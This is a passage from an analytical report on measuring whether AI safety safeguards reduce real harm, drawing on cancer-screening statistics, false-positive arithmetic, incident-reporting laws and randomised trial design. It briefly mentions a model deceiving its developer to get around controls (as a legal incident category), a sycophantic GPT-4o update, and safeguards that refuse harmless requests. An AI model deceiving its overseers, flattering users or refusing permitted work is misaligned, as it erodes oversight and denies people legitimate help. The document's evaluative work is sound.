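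For a chatbot, the equivalent of prevalence is the rate of harmful answers in a random sample of all conversations, including those no classifier flagged.

### What periodic checks tend to find

Length bias, the tendency of periodic checks to find long-lasting cases more often than brief ones, should also affect AI safety data. For example, a company might review all active accounts once a week. If 100 accounts run scams for 60 days each during the year and another 100 do so for a single day, the review can catch all of the first group but only about 14 of the second. About seven in eight of the accounts it catches will then be persistent. Staff who study only these accounts will conclude that most scammers are persistent, and a classifier trained on them will get better at finding persistent scammers.

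Sampling messages has a similar effect, because a randomly chosen message is 100 times as likely to come from a conversation with 200 messages as from a conversation with two. Long conversations matter for problems such as emotional reliance. But someone who asks one question about a lethal dose and then leaves may be in more danger, and the company has only one chance to notice.

This parallel is also an inference, and it is weaker than the one for lead time. Slow tumours are usually less deadly, so length bias makes medical screening look better than it is. But persistent abusers are not necessarily less harmful than quick ones, since a scammer who works for two months may well cheat more people than one who works for a day. An evaluator therefore can't assume in advance which way the bias distorts the picture of abuse. A company could reduce the problem by sampling short and long conversations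 separately, then weighting each group by its share of the total.

Investigations of organised groups may be more likely to find elaborate operations in the same way. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that led from AI-generated social media posts to a supposed Israel-based think tank, copied academic work and an index that presented Russia favourably. An operation this elaborate leaves many traces for investigators to follow, yet OpenAI thought this one had reached relatively small audiences.

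### False positives and needless flags

A flag can be wrong, and even a correct flag can be unnecessary. If 0.15% of a million chatbot users show signs of suicidal planning, in line with OpenAI's estimate, that is 1,500 people. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 90% of them, or 1,350. If it also has 99% specificity, it correctly ignores 99% of the other 998,500 users and wrongly flags the remaining 9,985. Only 12% of its 11,335 flags are correct.

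Most of the 1,350 people it flags correctly would not have attempted suicide either, because many more people think about suicide than attempt it. Suppose that 2% of the 1,350 would have made an attempt in the following months. The table shows what happens if the company then improves the detector's specificity.

| Flagged users | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| No signs of suicidal planning (false positives) | 9,985 | 999 |
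| Signs, but would not have attempted suicide | 1,323 | 1,323 |
| Signs, and would have attempted suicide | 27 | 27 |
| Total | 11,335 | 2,349 |

The better detector removes nine-tenths of the false positives, and 57% of its flags are now correct. The middle row, the equivalent of overdiagnosis, does not change, because these people do show the signs and a more accurate detector of signs will still flag them. Many are in real distress and may be glad of help, so "needless" is too strong a word for a friendly message, but it is accurate when the response creates an emergency that would otherwise never have happened.

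The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) includes a similar calculation for lie detectors. The example assumes 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the evidence supports. If examiners set the test to catch most spies, it catches eight, but 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If they set it to avoid false alarms, only 39 loyal employees fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. The second setting still classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, so a company could report excellent accuracy for a test that misses most spies.

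The council concluded that agencies that use the polygraph at all should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors can work with an imperfect screening test when a more accurate follow-up test exists, but the polygraph has no such follow-up. An AI company can have a person read each flagged conversation, which should remove many of the 9,985 false positives. But the reviewer can't reliably tell the 27 from the 1,323, because the two groups differ in what they will do later.

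*Can AI Break the (Mathematical) Law?*, an essay by the blogger wildetruth, puts mammography, polygraphs and Chat Control (a set of European proposals for scanning private messages) in the same mathematical class because all of them look for something rare with an uncertain test. The essay accepts that better technology can reduce both false positives and false negatives at once, but does not accept that it can remove the trade-off between them.

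### Software flaws that nobody attacks

Software security has better data on needless detection than most areas of AI safety do, because researchers publish flaws in a common catalogue and track which ones attackers use. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that only about 6% of 237,687 published flaws had ever been observed in attacks.

AI has greatly increased the number of known flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) counted 1,061 published flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic's Claude models look for flaws, had reported 23,019 findings. Of these, 126 had become entries in the public catalogue, and attackers had used one.

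*Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) comes close to describing overdiagnosis, though it doesn't use the term. It predicts that the share of flaws that attackers use will keep falling as researchers find more flaws that nobody bothers to attack. A company's count of the flaws its model has found is therefore something like a screening programme's count of the cancers it has found, because both can include cases that would never have caused harm.

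But some of the other 94% of the flaws Cyentia studied were never attacked because somebody fixed them in time, just as some cancers never kill because doctors treat them. The 94% is therefore at best an upper limit on needless detection. The AI-found flaws have also had little time to cause harm. Cyentia found that, among flaws attackers eventually use, half are first attacked only after about four and a half months.

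Readers who look only at the falling percentage can also miss that the number of attacked flaws is rising. Garrity found that the number of flaws newly known to be under attack rose by 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with the previous six months, while the number of newly published flaws rose by 45%. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's security researchers, whose count is much smaller, found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Many AI-found flaws are also serious. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reported that half of them can let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer.

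### What wrong and needless flags cost

The AI equivalents of unneeded cancer treatment are hard to measure, and much of the public evidence consists of error counts and individual cases.

Meta estimated in 2025 that about one in ten of its removals was a mistake. It also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, but 0.1% of 100 billion posts is 100 million posts. Meta's *False Positive Volume* adds that the number of mistakes grows with the amount of enforcement even if the error rate stays the same.

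Appeals are a poor substitute for measuring errors. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. The reversals amounted to 0.12% of bans, but appeals amounted to less than 4%, and nobody knows how many of the users who didn't appeal had good grounds to. An appeal also settles only whether a user broke the rules, not whether they would have hurt anybody.

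Police referrals are the most serious of the common responses. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for that figure. To judge it, a reader would need to know how many referrals concerned a real threat, how many people the police visited needlessly, and how many users committed violence without having been referred.

A 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting outside her gym with flowers and a gun. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and local detectives compared the chats with texts he had sent her. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026). The referral may have saved the ex-girlfriend's life. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that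 a Florida woman faced a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. If she would never have acted on them, the safeguard did her serious harm and protected no one. No one can observe what would have happened in either case without the report, just as a doctor can't tell which patient's cancer would have stayed harmless.

Fear of such reports could also drive people away. Huxiu notes that OpenAI refers threats against others but not threats of self-harm, and that users who worry about monitoring may censor themselves, making people who need help harder to find. This effect is plausible but unmeasured. The harm would also make the detection figures look better, because people who hide their thoughts aren't flagged.

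Refused help is less dramatic but affects more people. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that under-18s will lose access to practical information about weapons on ChatGPT, and Rijo notes that this applies even if they show no violent intent. Most of these teenagers presumably pose no danger. Some refusals are also hard to notice. In June 2026, after a backlash described in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Anthropic said it would start telling people when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns. People who don't know they have received a weaker answer can't appeal or look elsewhere, and the company has no complaint to count.

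### Running a detector without acting on it

Doctors practically never leave a detected cancer untreated to see whether it was harmless, as The Cancer Letter notes. An AI company can do something similar by running a detector silently, recording its flags without acting on them.

The company randomly assigns users to two groups and runs the detector in both, but responds to flags in only one. The other is a holdback group, whose users do not receive the new safeguard for a set time. Because the same detector flags users in both groups, the flagged users should be alike apart from chance. The company then counts harms in both groups from the day of each user's first flag. Later flags are less useful for comparison because the response may have changed how users behave.

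Suppose each group has a million users and the detector flags 11,335 people in each, as in the earlier example. Suppose also, for simplicity, that nobody flagged by mistake comes to harm. In the silent group, 27 flagged people attempt suicide, compared with 18 in the other group.

In the silent group, 11,308 of the 11,335 flagged users came to no harm although nobody intervened, so those flags were needless. Comparing the two groups shows that the response prevented nine attempts, or one for every 1,260 flags. A difference that small could easily be chance, so a real comparison would need many more users. The company should also compare harm among all users in each group, including those it never flagged, because a response can drive people to hide their distress or leave for a worse service.

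Without a silent group, the company's response prevents evaluators from seeing what would have happened if it had not acted. wildetruth describes the same problem with bail, where nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The essay contrasts this with a study of Danish doctors who prescribed antibiotics for suspected urinary infections before the laboratory results came back. The results arrived about three days later whatever the doctor had decided, so the researchers could check every decision. A silent group puts a safeguard evaluator in a position closer to that of those researchers.

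A company can't ignore a flag for child abuse or a specific threat to kill someone just to see what happens. It could act on all the clearest cases and randomise only the doubtful ones, where it doesn't know whether acting helps. Or it could keep its existing protections for everyone and test an additional response in one group. The first design would measure the effect for fewer people, and the second would measure the effect of a smaller change, but neither would leave anyone with less protection than before.

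### Where the comparison with cancer breaks down

Unlike tumours, offenders can learn how they are detected. The National Research Council warned that spies might train themselves to beat the polygraph, and that the most dangerous would have the strongest incentive to do so. A detector's sensitivity can therefore fall after launch, particularly for the worst offenders. Running a detector silently may overstate how well it will work later, because people have no reason to evade a system that never acts on what it detects.

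The council also thought that polygraphs might deter some people from spying, even if the test was poor at catching those who tried. A safeguard could likewise deter people from attempting abuse because they expect to be caught. The company would then detect fewer cases and might wrongly conclude that its detector was getting worse. Comparing random groups of users can also miss this benefit, since would-be offenders who don't know which group they are in may be deterred in both.

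Unlike detecting a tumour, detecting a software flaw can bring the harm forward. An AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, and within four days of the flaw's publication Google saw a group of attackers using it. Five more groups followed within the week. Publishing the flaw let customers protect themselves, but it also alerted attackers to it.

Some responses to a flag are also far less burdensome than surgery. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes child-safety tools, announced in November 2026, that include messages to interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. In the invented example, preventing one suicide attempt took 1,260 flags. Showing a helpline number to 1,260 people would be a small burden for that benefit, even if nearly all of them were never going to hurt themselves, but sending the police to their homes would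 be a much larger one.

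## Choosing which harm to count and where to find it

Researchers have rarely studied what happens to people who receive a helpline message or a police visit, which determines whether these responses do more good than harm. In *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026) searched six databases for studies of how chatbots respond when someone discloses a risk of suicide or self-harm, and kept 29 of the 1,042 studies they screened. Twenty only audited chatbots' replies, two developed chatbots or evaluation methods, one tried to get around safeguards, and six combined approaches.

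In these studies, chatbots' replies were generally supportive but were worst when the risk was ambiguous or moderate, and no chatbot suggested unprompted that a user limit access to firearms or medications. Kelly and colleagues call for research that follows up with users and measures clinical outcomes. Many existing studies have no users to follow up with because, as *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* notes, researchers usually write the prompts themselves and test a single exchange.

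Evaluators have to define harm before they can count it among real users. They should write the definition down before seeing any results, because afterwards it is easy to find a definition under which harm decreased.

### Harm, time window and denominator

"Self-harm" is too vague to count. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, distinguishes suicidal behaviour from injuries that people inflict on themselves without wanting to die. The two often occur in the same people, but a safeguard might reduce one and not the other. A usable definition would be "suicide, or self-harm that needed hospital treatment", with a separate count for each.

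The definition should also specify who suffers the harm. In self-harm cases it is the user, but the victim of fraud or sexualised images has usually never used the product, so the company has no account or contact details for them.

The time window should start at the same point for everyone, such as the day of random assignment, for the same reason that cancer researchers count deaths from that day. Its length depends on the harm. Saltz and Leibowicz quote the suicide researcher Robert Litman, who said that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will kill themselves over the next couple of years. A 30-day window would miss most of those deaths, while a ten-year window would include many that had nothing to do with a chatbot. The evaluator also needs a later cut-off for collecting records, because a coroner may take months to rule on a death, and a woman may not discover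 a fake nude of herself until long after someone posted it.

The choice of denominator can decide the result. Suppose a company has 100,000 users who have a million conversations a year, and 50 of these users injure themselves. The company adds a safeguard that ends risky conversations early, and users respond by starting new ones. There are now two million conversations and still 50 injuries, so the rate per conversation has halved without preventing any injuries. Injuries per user would be a better measure here. The count of users should include those who have left, since the safeguard may be why they left. For harm to other people, the denominator should be everyone exposed, such as all adults in a region or all pupils at a group of schools.

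### Adding different harms together

Because grave harms are rare, an evaluator may want to combine them with milder ones in a composite endpoint, which counts several kinds of event as one outcome. This gives the evaluator more events to compare, but most of them will be mild. The table shows invented results for two groups of a million users, where each event happened to a different person.

| Event | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
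|---|---|---|
| User reports an upsetting conversation | 1,000 | 800 |
| Self-harm that needed hospital treatment | 50 | 60 |
| Suicide | 4 | 6 |
| **Composite, all events equal** | 1,054 | 866 |
| **Composite, weights of 1, 10 and 50** | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| **Composite, weights of 1, 50 and 1,000** | 7,500 | 9,800 |

The unweighted composite falls by 18%, even though hospital cases and suicides both rise. Severity weights correct for this by counting grave events more heavily, but the result then depends on the weights. One set shows no difference, and the other shows 31% more harm. There is no correct number of upsetting conversations to equate with a death, so the evaluator should choose the weights in advance and show the result under several sets. Heavy weights also make the total less stable. The two extra suicides account for 2,000 of the 2,300 extra points in the last row, and a difference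 between four and six could easily be chance.

Some studies count only each person's first event, so someone who reports an upsetting conversation in March and attempts suicide in May would count as a mild case. Classifying people by their worst event avoids this. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that applies a similar rule to conversations. It rates a chatbot on five dimensions and bases each rating on the worst thing the chatbot does on that dimension, so kind remarks cannot offset a dangerous one.

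A composite measure of harm is easiest to defend when its parts are about equally serious and the safeguard is expected to affect them all in the same direction. Readers still need to see the results for each part separately.

### What each source misses

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Company logs | What the system produced and how users reacted | Anything that happens outside the product |
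| User surveys | Distress and losses that no authority recorded | People who died, left or did not answer |
| Hospital and death records | Serious injuries and deaths, whichever product people used | Injuries treated at home, and often whether an injury was deliberate |
| Police and fraud reports | Crimes that victims reported, often with the sum lost | Victims who feel ashamed, see no point in reporting or have not noticed |
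| Insurance claims | The cost of insured losses and treatment | Uninsured people and losses that the policy excludes |
| Abuse hotlines | Images that somebody found and reported | Images that circulate privately |
| Public incident databases | New kinds of harm, with details of individual cases | Most incidents, and the number of people exposed |

An incomplete source can still give a fair comparison if it misses the same share of cases in both groups. Suppose 100 people lose money to scams in a group without a safeguard, and 80 do in a group whose safeguard warns users about scams. If one victim in ten goes to the police, the police will record 10 cases in the first group and 8 in the second. That is still a 20% reduction, although with so few cases it could easily be due to chance. But if the warning also tells people how to report fraud, two in ten victims in the second group might go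 to the police, who would then record 16 cases. A safeguard that prevented 20 frauds would seem to have increased fraud by 60%. The evaluator could check for this by asking a random sample of both groups whether they had lost money and whether they had reported it.

Few of these sources record whether AI was involved. A hospital, for example, is unlikely to ask which chatbot a patient uses. In a randomised comparison, the evaluator can count all cases of self-harm in both groups, because any difference beyond chance should come from the safeguard. However, cases unrelated to the chatbot add random variation, so the study has to be larger.

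Public databases of AI incidents are useful for discovering harms that an evaluator had not thought of, but their counts are an unreliable measure of harm because they depend on press coverage. The AI Incident Database collects incidents that people submit, mostly with news stories as evidence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's (OECD's) AI Incidents Monitor uses software to find incidents in the news. If the true number of incidents fell from 1,000 to 800 while the share that journalists covered rose from 2% to 5%, a database's count would double from 20 to 40.

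Better reporting also raises the count of incidents. The European Commission (2025) wrote in draft guidelines that it wants EU incident reporting to match the OECD's framework where possible, which should make cases easier to compare but may add to the count. The same incident may also be counted more than once. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must look for serious incidents in media reports and incident databases, so an evaluator who adds up newspaper, database and company reports could count the same event three times.

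### Linking records without exposing people

Hospital and death records are usually the best source for self-harm, but they do not show which patients used a chatbot. Researchers can identify them through record linkage, which matches people in one set of records with the same people in another. Matching is easy if both sets include a national identity number. Otherwise researchers compare names, birth dates and addresses, and accept matches that are probably right. Many chatbot accounts have little more than an email address, so researchers would fail to match many users. Missed matches lower the count in both groups being compared. If researchers match a user to the wrong person, they may count a stranger's injury as the user's, which makes the groups look more alike and can hide a real effect.

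Carelessly linking chatbot records to hospital records would reveal to the company which of its users had been in hospital, and to the hospital which of its patients had talked to a chatbot about suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz note that most AI systems have no access to medical history, and no safe way to ask for it that complies with US health privacy law. Replacing email addresses with scrambled codes may not protect people's privacy, because anyone who has a list of addresses and knows the method can generate the same codes and look people up.

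A safer arrangement uses a trusted third party. The company sends it each user's identity and study group, but no conversations. The health service sends identities and dates of injuries. The third party matches the two lists, removes the identities and gives the evaluator only totals for each group. Health researchers in countries such as Australia already keep identities and medical details apart in a similar way. Very small totals can still reveal who someone is, so the third party should withhold those.

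Evaluators can also ask users for permission. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, particularly if the refusers are hiding how distressed they are. If evaluators ask everyone before assigning them to groups, the comparison will still be fair, but the result may not apply to the people who refused.

### What the law requires companies to report

New laws require AI companies to report some incidents, but most reports will be of limited use for judging a safeguard. In the table, a process count is the number of times a safeguard acted, whether or not it helped.

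| Law | What the company must report | Deadlines and dates | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Within 15 days at most; high-risk rules apply from December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 | Outcomes, but no denominator |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving the largest models | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; yearly state summary from January 1, 2027 | Outcomes for three kinds of incident, neither for the fourth |
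| New York's RAISE Act | The same incidents as SB 53 | From January 1, 2027, within 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk; yearly state summary from January 1, 2028 | The same as SB 53 |
| California's SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals, plus the company's protocols | Yearly from July 1, 2027 | A process count; the protocols are neither |

Article 73 comes closest to requiring companies to count harm. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights as serious incidents. But *Article 73* requires a report only once the company has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. If a user dies and nobody at the company connects the death to its system, the company will not report it.

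The duty was scheduled to take effect in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept it but postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2027 to sensitive uses such as emotion recognition, and from August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Article 73 will therefore have little practical effect before December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), some companies will from then on report to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities.

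A general chatbot is not high-risk just because people confide in it, but the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. The postponement did not change that duty. Under the code of practice, they have 15 days from learning that their model was involved to report serious harm to someone's health, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

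California's SB 53 has a much higher threshold. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- death or injury that results from someone stealing, altering or gaining unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident
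- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The last kind can occur without hurting anyone, so it is a warning sign rather than an outcome. A single suicide after a conversation with a chatbot would normally fall outside all four kinds, as would thousands of separate frauds. California's first summary, due in January 2027, could therefore contain no incidents even if chatbots had contributed to many such harms during the period it covers. Outsiders will find it hard to examine individual cases because the law exempts the reports from public records requests.

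New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026. The law firm Davis Polk describes the act's incident criteria as the same as California's, with a shorter reporting deadline. The act's text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also keeps individual reports from the public.

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (SB 243, 2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must report how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. As with Anthropic's counts of child abuse material, readers won't be able to tell why the figure rose or fell. The law allows only this count and the protocols in the report, so a company can't even add its number of users.

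### Judging cases without knowing the group

Some outcomes, such as death, need no interpretation, but someone has to decide whether an overdose was deliberate or whether an image shows a recognisable person. Those decisions can suggest an effect where there is none. Suppose the groups with and without a safeguard each have 200 overdoses of uncertain intent. Judges who know which group is which and hope the safeguard works might call 100 of them deliberate in the group without it but only 80 in the group with it. Their bias alone would then produce an apparent 20% reduction.

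Blinded adjudication keeps experts' judgments from being biased by knowing whether a case came from the group with the safeguard or the group without it. Several experts judge each case separately, using a written definition of the harm. Someone first has to remove clues about the group from the file, such as a crisis banner that only one group could have seen. The search for cases also has to be equally thorough in both groups. If the safeguard's own alerts bring cases to the experts' attention, the experts will find more harm in the group that has the safeguard.

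Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations without knowing which chatbot had taken part. All three agreed on about 75% of the 450 ratings, and two of the three agreed on nearly all the rest. Overall agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high enough for the ratings to be usable, but about a quarter of them would have been open to dispute if only one clinician had made them.

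### Counting the harm a safeguard causes

The evaluator should list in advance the ways the safeguard itself could hurt people, and count those harms in both groups over the same period. Police visits and compulsory hospital stays also happen to people without it, so only the difference between the groups is due to the safeguard.

Saltz and Leibowicz describe several harms that suicide safeguards can cause. A chatbot that ends the conversation may abandon someone in the middle of a crisis. An emergency call can bring armed police to someone from a minority group at higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid helplines because they fear being hospitalized against their will. People no longer in acute distress can suffer in the mental health system after being labeled high-risk.

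The table applies the steps to three safeguards. The time windows are suggestions.

| Safeguard | Endpoint | Denominator | Source | Harms it may cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm response | Suicides, and self-harm that needed hospital treatment, within 12 months | All users assigned to each group, including those who leave | Linked hospital and death records | Unwanted police visits, compulsory hospital stays, people who stop seeking help |
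| Block on sexualised images of real people | People who appear in a published image within 6 months | Everyone exposed, such as all pupils at the schools studied | Anonymous surveys of those people, plus hotline reports | Refusals of lawful medical, artistic or consensual images |
| Block on fraud scripts | Number of victims and money lost within 12 months | All adults in the area studied | Victim surveys, plus police and bank reports | Refusals of honest business messages, or of help to someone checking a suspicious email |

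The self-harm response is the easiest of the three to study through the company's own users because it is the only one that protects the people who receive it.

For sexualised images, a company can at least count how many its system produces. Since December 2, 2026, EU law has banned AI systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. Under Regulation 2026/1744, whether safeguards are reasonable depends partly on whether they make such images less likely. The regulation also gives examples of what the ban does not cover, such as medical simulations, and virtual clothes fitting that exposes no intimate parts or has the person's consent. An evaluator could use these examples to test for wrongful refusals. But counting one system's images misses those that people make with other systems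 instead, so evaluators still need to survey possible victims.

Fraud is the hardest of the three to trace. A scammer's victims may live in a dozen countries, and few of them will know whether a chatbot wrote the message that fooled them. A company could block fraud scripts for a random half of its users, but to learn which half had done more harm, the evaluator would need police or banks to trace each loss to the account used to write the script.

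## Running a randomised trial of a live safeguard

The most reliable way to learn whether a safeguard reduces harm is to assign it at random, as cancer researchers do with screening. Technology companies already have the software for this because they routinely test new features on a random share of users. OpenAI ran such a test before launching its sycophantic GPT-4o update, but it looked at thumbs-up ratings instead of harm.

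### Users, households, schools or regions

An evaluator first has to decide what to randomise. Individual users are the natural choice for a self-harm response because it mainly protects the person who receives it. The company should assign people rather than accounts where it can, because someone with two accounts could otherwise end up in both groups.

Other safeguards affect people around the user. A parent who gets crisis alerts about one teenager will probably watch a brother or sister more closely too. If the siblings are in different trial groups, both may benefit, and the trial will understate the alerts' effect. Randomising households avoids this. A block on sexualised images mostly protects a user's classmates, so applying it to half the pupils in a school would reduce the danger to everyone there. The evaluator would need to randomise whole schools, which is feasible for accounts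 that schools provide but much harder for private ones.

Trials that randomise groups need more people. Pupils at the same school resemble each other, so each extra pupil adds less information. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people in each group, and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than people in different groups) to 1 (identical). With 1,000 pupils per school, even a ρ of 0.001 doubles the number of pupils needed.

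Randomising by region suits a safeguard whose effects spread through a community, such as a scam warning that people pass on to relatives. But a company can rarely randomise many regions. With four regions, there are only six ways to choose two for the safeguard, so even a useless safeguard would have a one-in-six chance of being assigned to the two regions with the lowest losses. With 12 regions, there are 924 ways to choose six, so the chance of it being assigned to the six regions with the lowest losses falls to one in 924.

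### Designs for different questions

The most direct design is a holdback group that goes without the new safeguard for months or years. Comparing this group with users who have the safeguard shows what it adds, including any effect on harm that develops slowly. The design fails if the company ends the trial before that harm could appear, or if staff quietly move worrying users out of the holdback group, which makes the two groups no longer comparable.

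In a stepped rollout, everyone eventually gets the safeguard, but in random order. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run trials of how AI affects human performance. One pointed out that companies often release products in phases anyway, so a trial need not cost much extra. The evaluator should compare early and late groups within the same month, since harm may also change with the season or with a new model. This design works for harms that respond quickly. If the last group waits only three months, the trial can't show what the safeguard does after a year.

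A company can also randomise when its detector flags a conversation. The software then picks one of two responses at random, such as showing a helpline number or offering to help the user write to a friend. Like silent-mode detection, this concentrates the trial on the few users who seem to be in danger. It works well for learning what people do in the next few minutes or days. But if the software picks again at every flag, one user may receive both responses over several weeks, and nobody can tell which of them affected a suicide attempt in the third month. To study lasting harm, the company should randomise each user at the first flag and keep that user on the same response. Neither version measures effects on people the detector never flags.

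When a company can't withhold a safeguard, because the law requires it or anyone can already turn it on, it can still randomise which users it encourages to use it. Suppose 10% of parents have turned on crisis alerts. The company sends reminders to a random half of parents, and use in that half rises to 30%. Over the next year, 500 in every 100,000 teenagers come to harm in the group without reminders, compared with 490 in the group with them. The difference can only come from the extra 20% of families who turned on alerts because of the reminders, so the alerts prevented 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 harms per 100,000 teenagers in those families.

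That figure applies only to families who turn on alerts because of a reminder. Families who would never turn them on may need them more. The calculation is also wrong if the reminder itself changes outcomes, for instance by prompting a parent to ask how their child is doing.

A company may instead want to loosen a safeguard, perhaps because it refuses too many harmless questions. That calls for a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the looser version is worse by more than a margin chosen in advance. The whole confidence interval for the difference in harm has to lie below that margin, so finding no significant difference is not enough.

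A margin that looks modest can allow a lot of harm. If a harm affects 5 in 1,000 people a year, allowing a 10% rise among 100 million users means accepting up to 50,000 extra victims a year. Carelessness in running the trial also favours the looser version, because errors that obscure differences between the two groups make the versions look equally safe. A company that loosened its safeguard five times, each time accepting a 10% rise over the previous version, could end up with 61% more harm, so it should keep comparing new versions with the original.

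### How many people a trial needs

A common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is:

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ δ²

Here p is the share of people who come to harm without the safeguard, and δ is the smallest change in that share that the trial should detect. The factor of 16 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level. If 5 in 1,000 people come to harm in a year, a 10% cut is 0.5 in 1,000, and the formula gives 16 × 0.005 × 0.995 ÷ 0.0005², or 318,400. The table shows the results for three possible trials, each designed to detect a 10% cut.

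| People enrolled | Share who come to harm in a year | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| All users, for a fairly common harm | 5 in 1,000 | about 320,000 |
| All users, for death | 14 in 100,000 | about 11 million |
| Only users who already show signs of risk | 3 in 100 | about 52,000 |

The death rate in the table is close to the yearly suicide rate in the United States. The three trials differ greatly in size, but each needs about 1,600 people to come to harm in the group without the safeguard. The number of harms determines how small an effect a trial can detect, so enrolling people at higher risk greatly reduces the number of participants needed. Larger effects are far easier to detect, and about 400 harms would be enough for a 20% cut.

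The largest chatbots have enough users for any of these trials. Even the trial that measures deaths would need about 23 million people in total, less than 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users in October 2025. Assigning them to groups would cost little, whereas the biology laboratory trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people, according to the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026).

Linking users to outcomes is much harder. Denmark has national identity numbers and good health registers, but only about six million people, so a trial measuring deaths would have to combine records from several countries. If researchers could match only 40% of users to their records, the company would have to enrol two and a half times as many users. It would be more practical for researchers to use self-harm that needed hospital treatment as the main outcome and report deaths separately, without expecting a clear result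 on deaths.

The true reduction may be smaller than 10%. In the earlier example, where one in ten suicide attempts depended on a bad answer, removing 65% of bad answers prevented 6.5% of attempts. If deaths followed the same pattern, a trial would need about 27 million people per group. If only one attempt in a hundred depended on a bad answer, it would need 2.7 billion per group. When such a trial finds no difference, the evaluator should report the largest benefit and the largest harm consistent with the data.

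Trials of AI have so far been small. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people in each group, a trial could reliably detect a change in an outcome's rate from 50% to about 77%, but not a much smaller one.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a 2025 paper on testing whether AI helps people do laboratory work, concludes from trial runs with volunteers that seeking statistical power in such studies makes no sense. It argues that they should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, because nobody currently uses the results for a single yes-or-no decision. That is reasonable for an early study of how people use a tool. But a company has to decide whether to keep a safeguard, and detailed descriptions of a few dozen users can't show whether it prevents one injury per 2,000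 people.

### What is different about testing AI

Unlike a drug, an AI model may change during a trial. During planning, one practitioner in Paskov and colleagues' study saw a model start refusing far more requests after an update that left its name unchanged. The team could no longer get the old version. METR noted that four new frontier models came out during the eight-week biology trial. Many more would come out during a year-long trial.

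If a company updates its model during the trial, it should update both groups at the same moment and record the date. Laboratory researchers can ask the developer for a fixed copy of the model, but freezing a live product would keep users for a year on a model that may be less safe than its successor. Updating both groups together keeps the comparison fair, but the safeguard's effect may change with the model. If it prevents 50 harms per 100,000 users with the old model and 10 with the new one, an average of 30 is wrong for both. The evaluator should report results for each period, and give most weight to the latest if there are enough cases.

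Many people also use several chatbots. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected more cheating than in drug trials, since people in the comparison group can easily get another AI model. Some researchers block websites or lend participants restricted laptops, but a company can't do that to ordinary customers. If 40% of risky conversations take place on other products, a safeguard that would have cut harm by 10% cuts it by only 6%, and the first trial in the table needs about 880,000 people per group instead of 320,000. The smaller effect is still the correct measure of what this company's safeguard achieves when other chatbots are available. A survey of both groups would show how much the use of other products reduced the effect.

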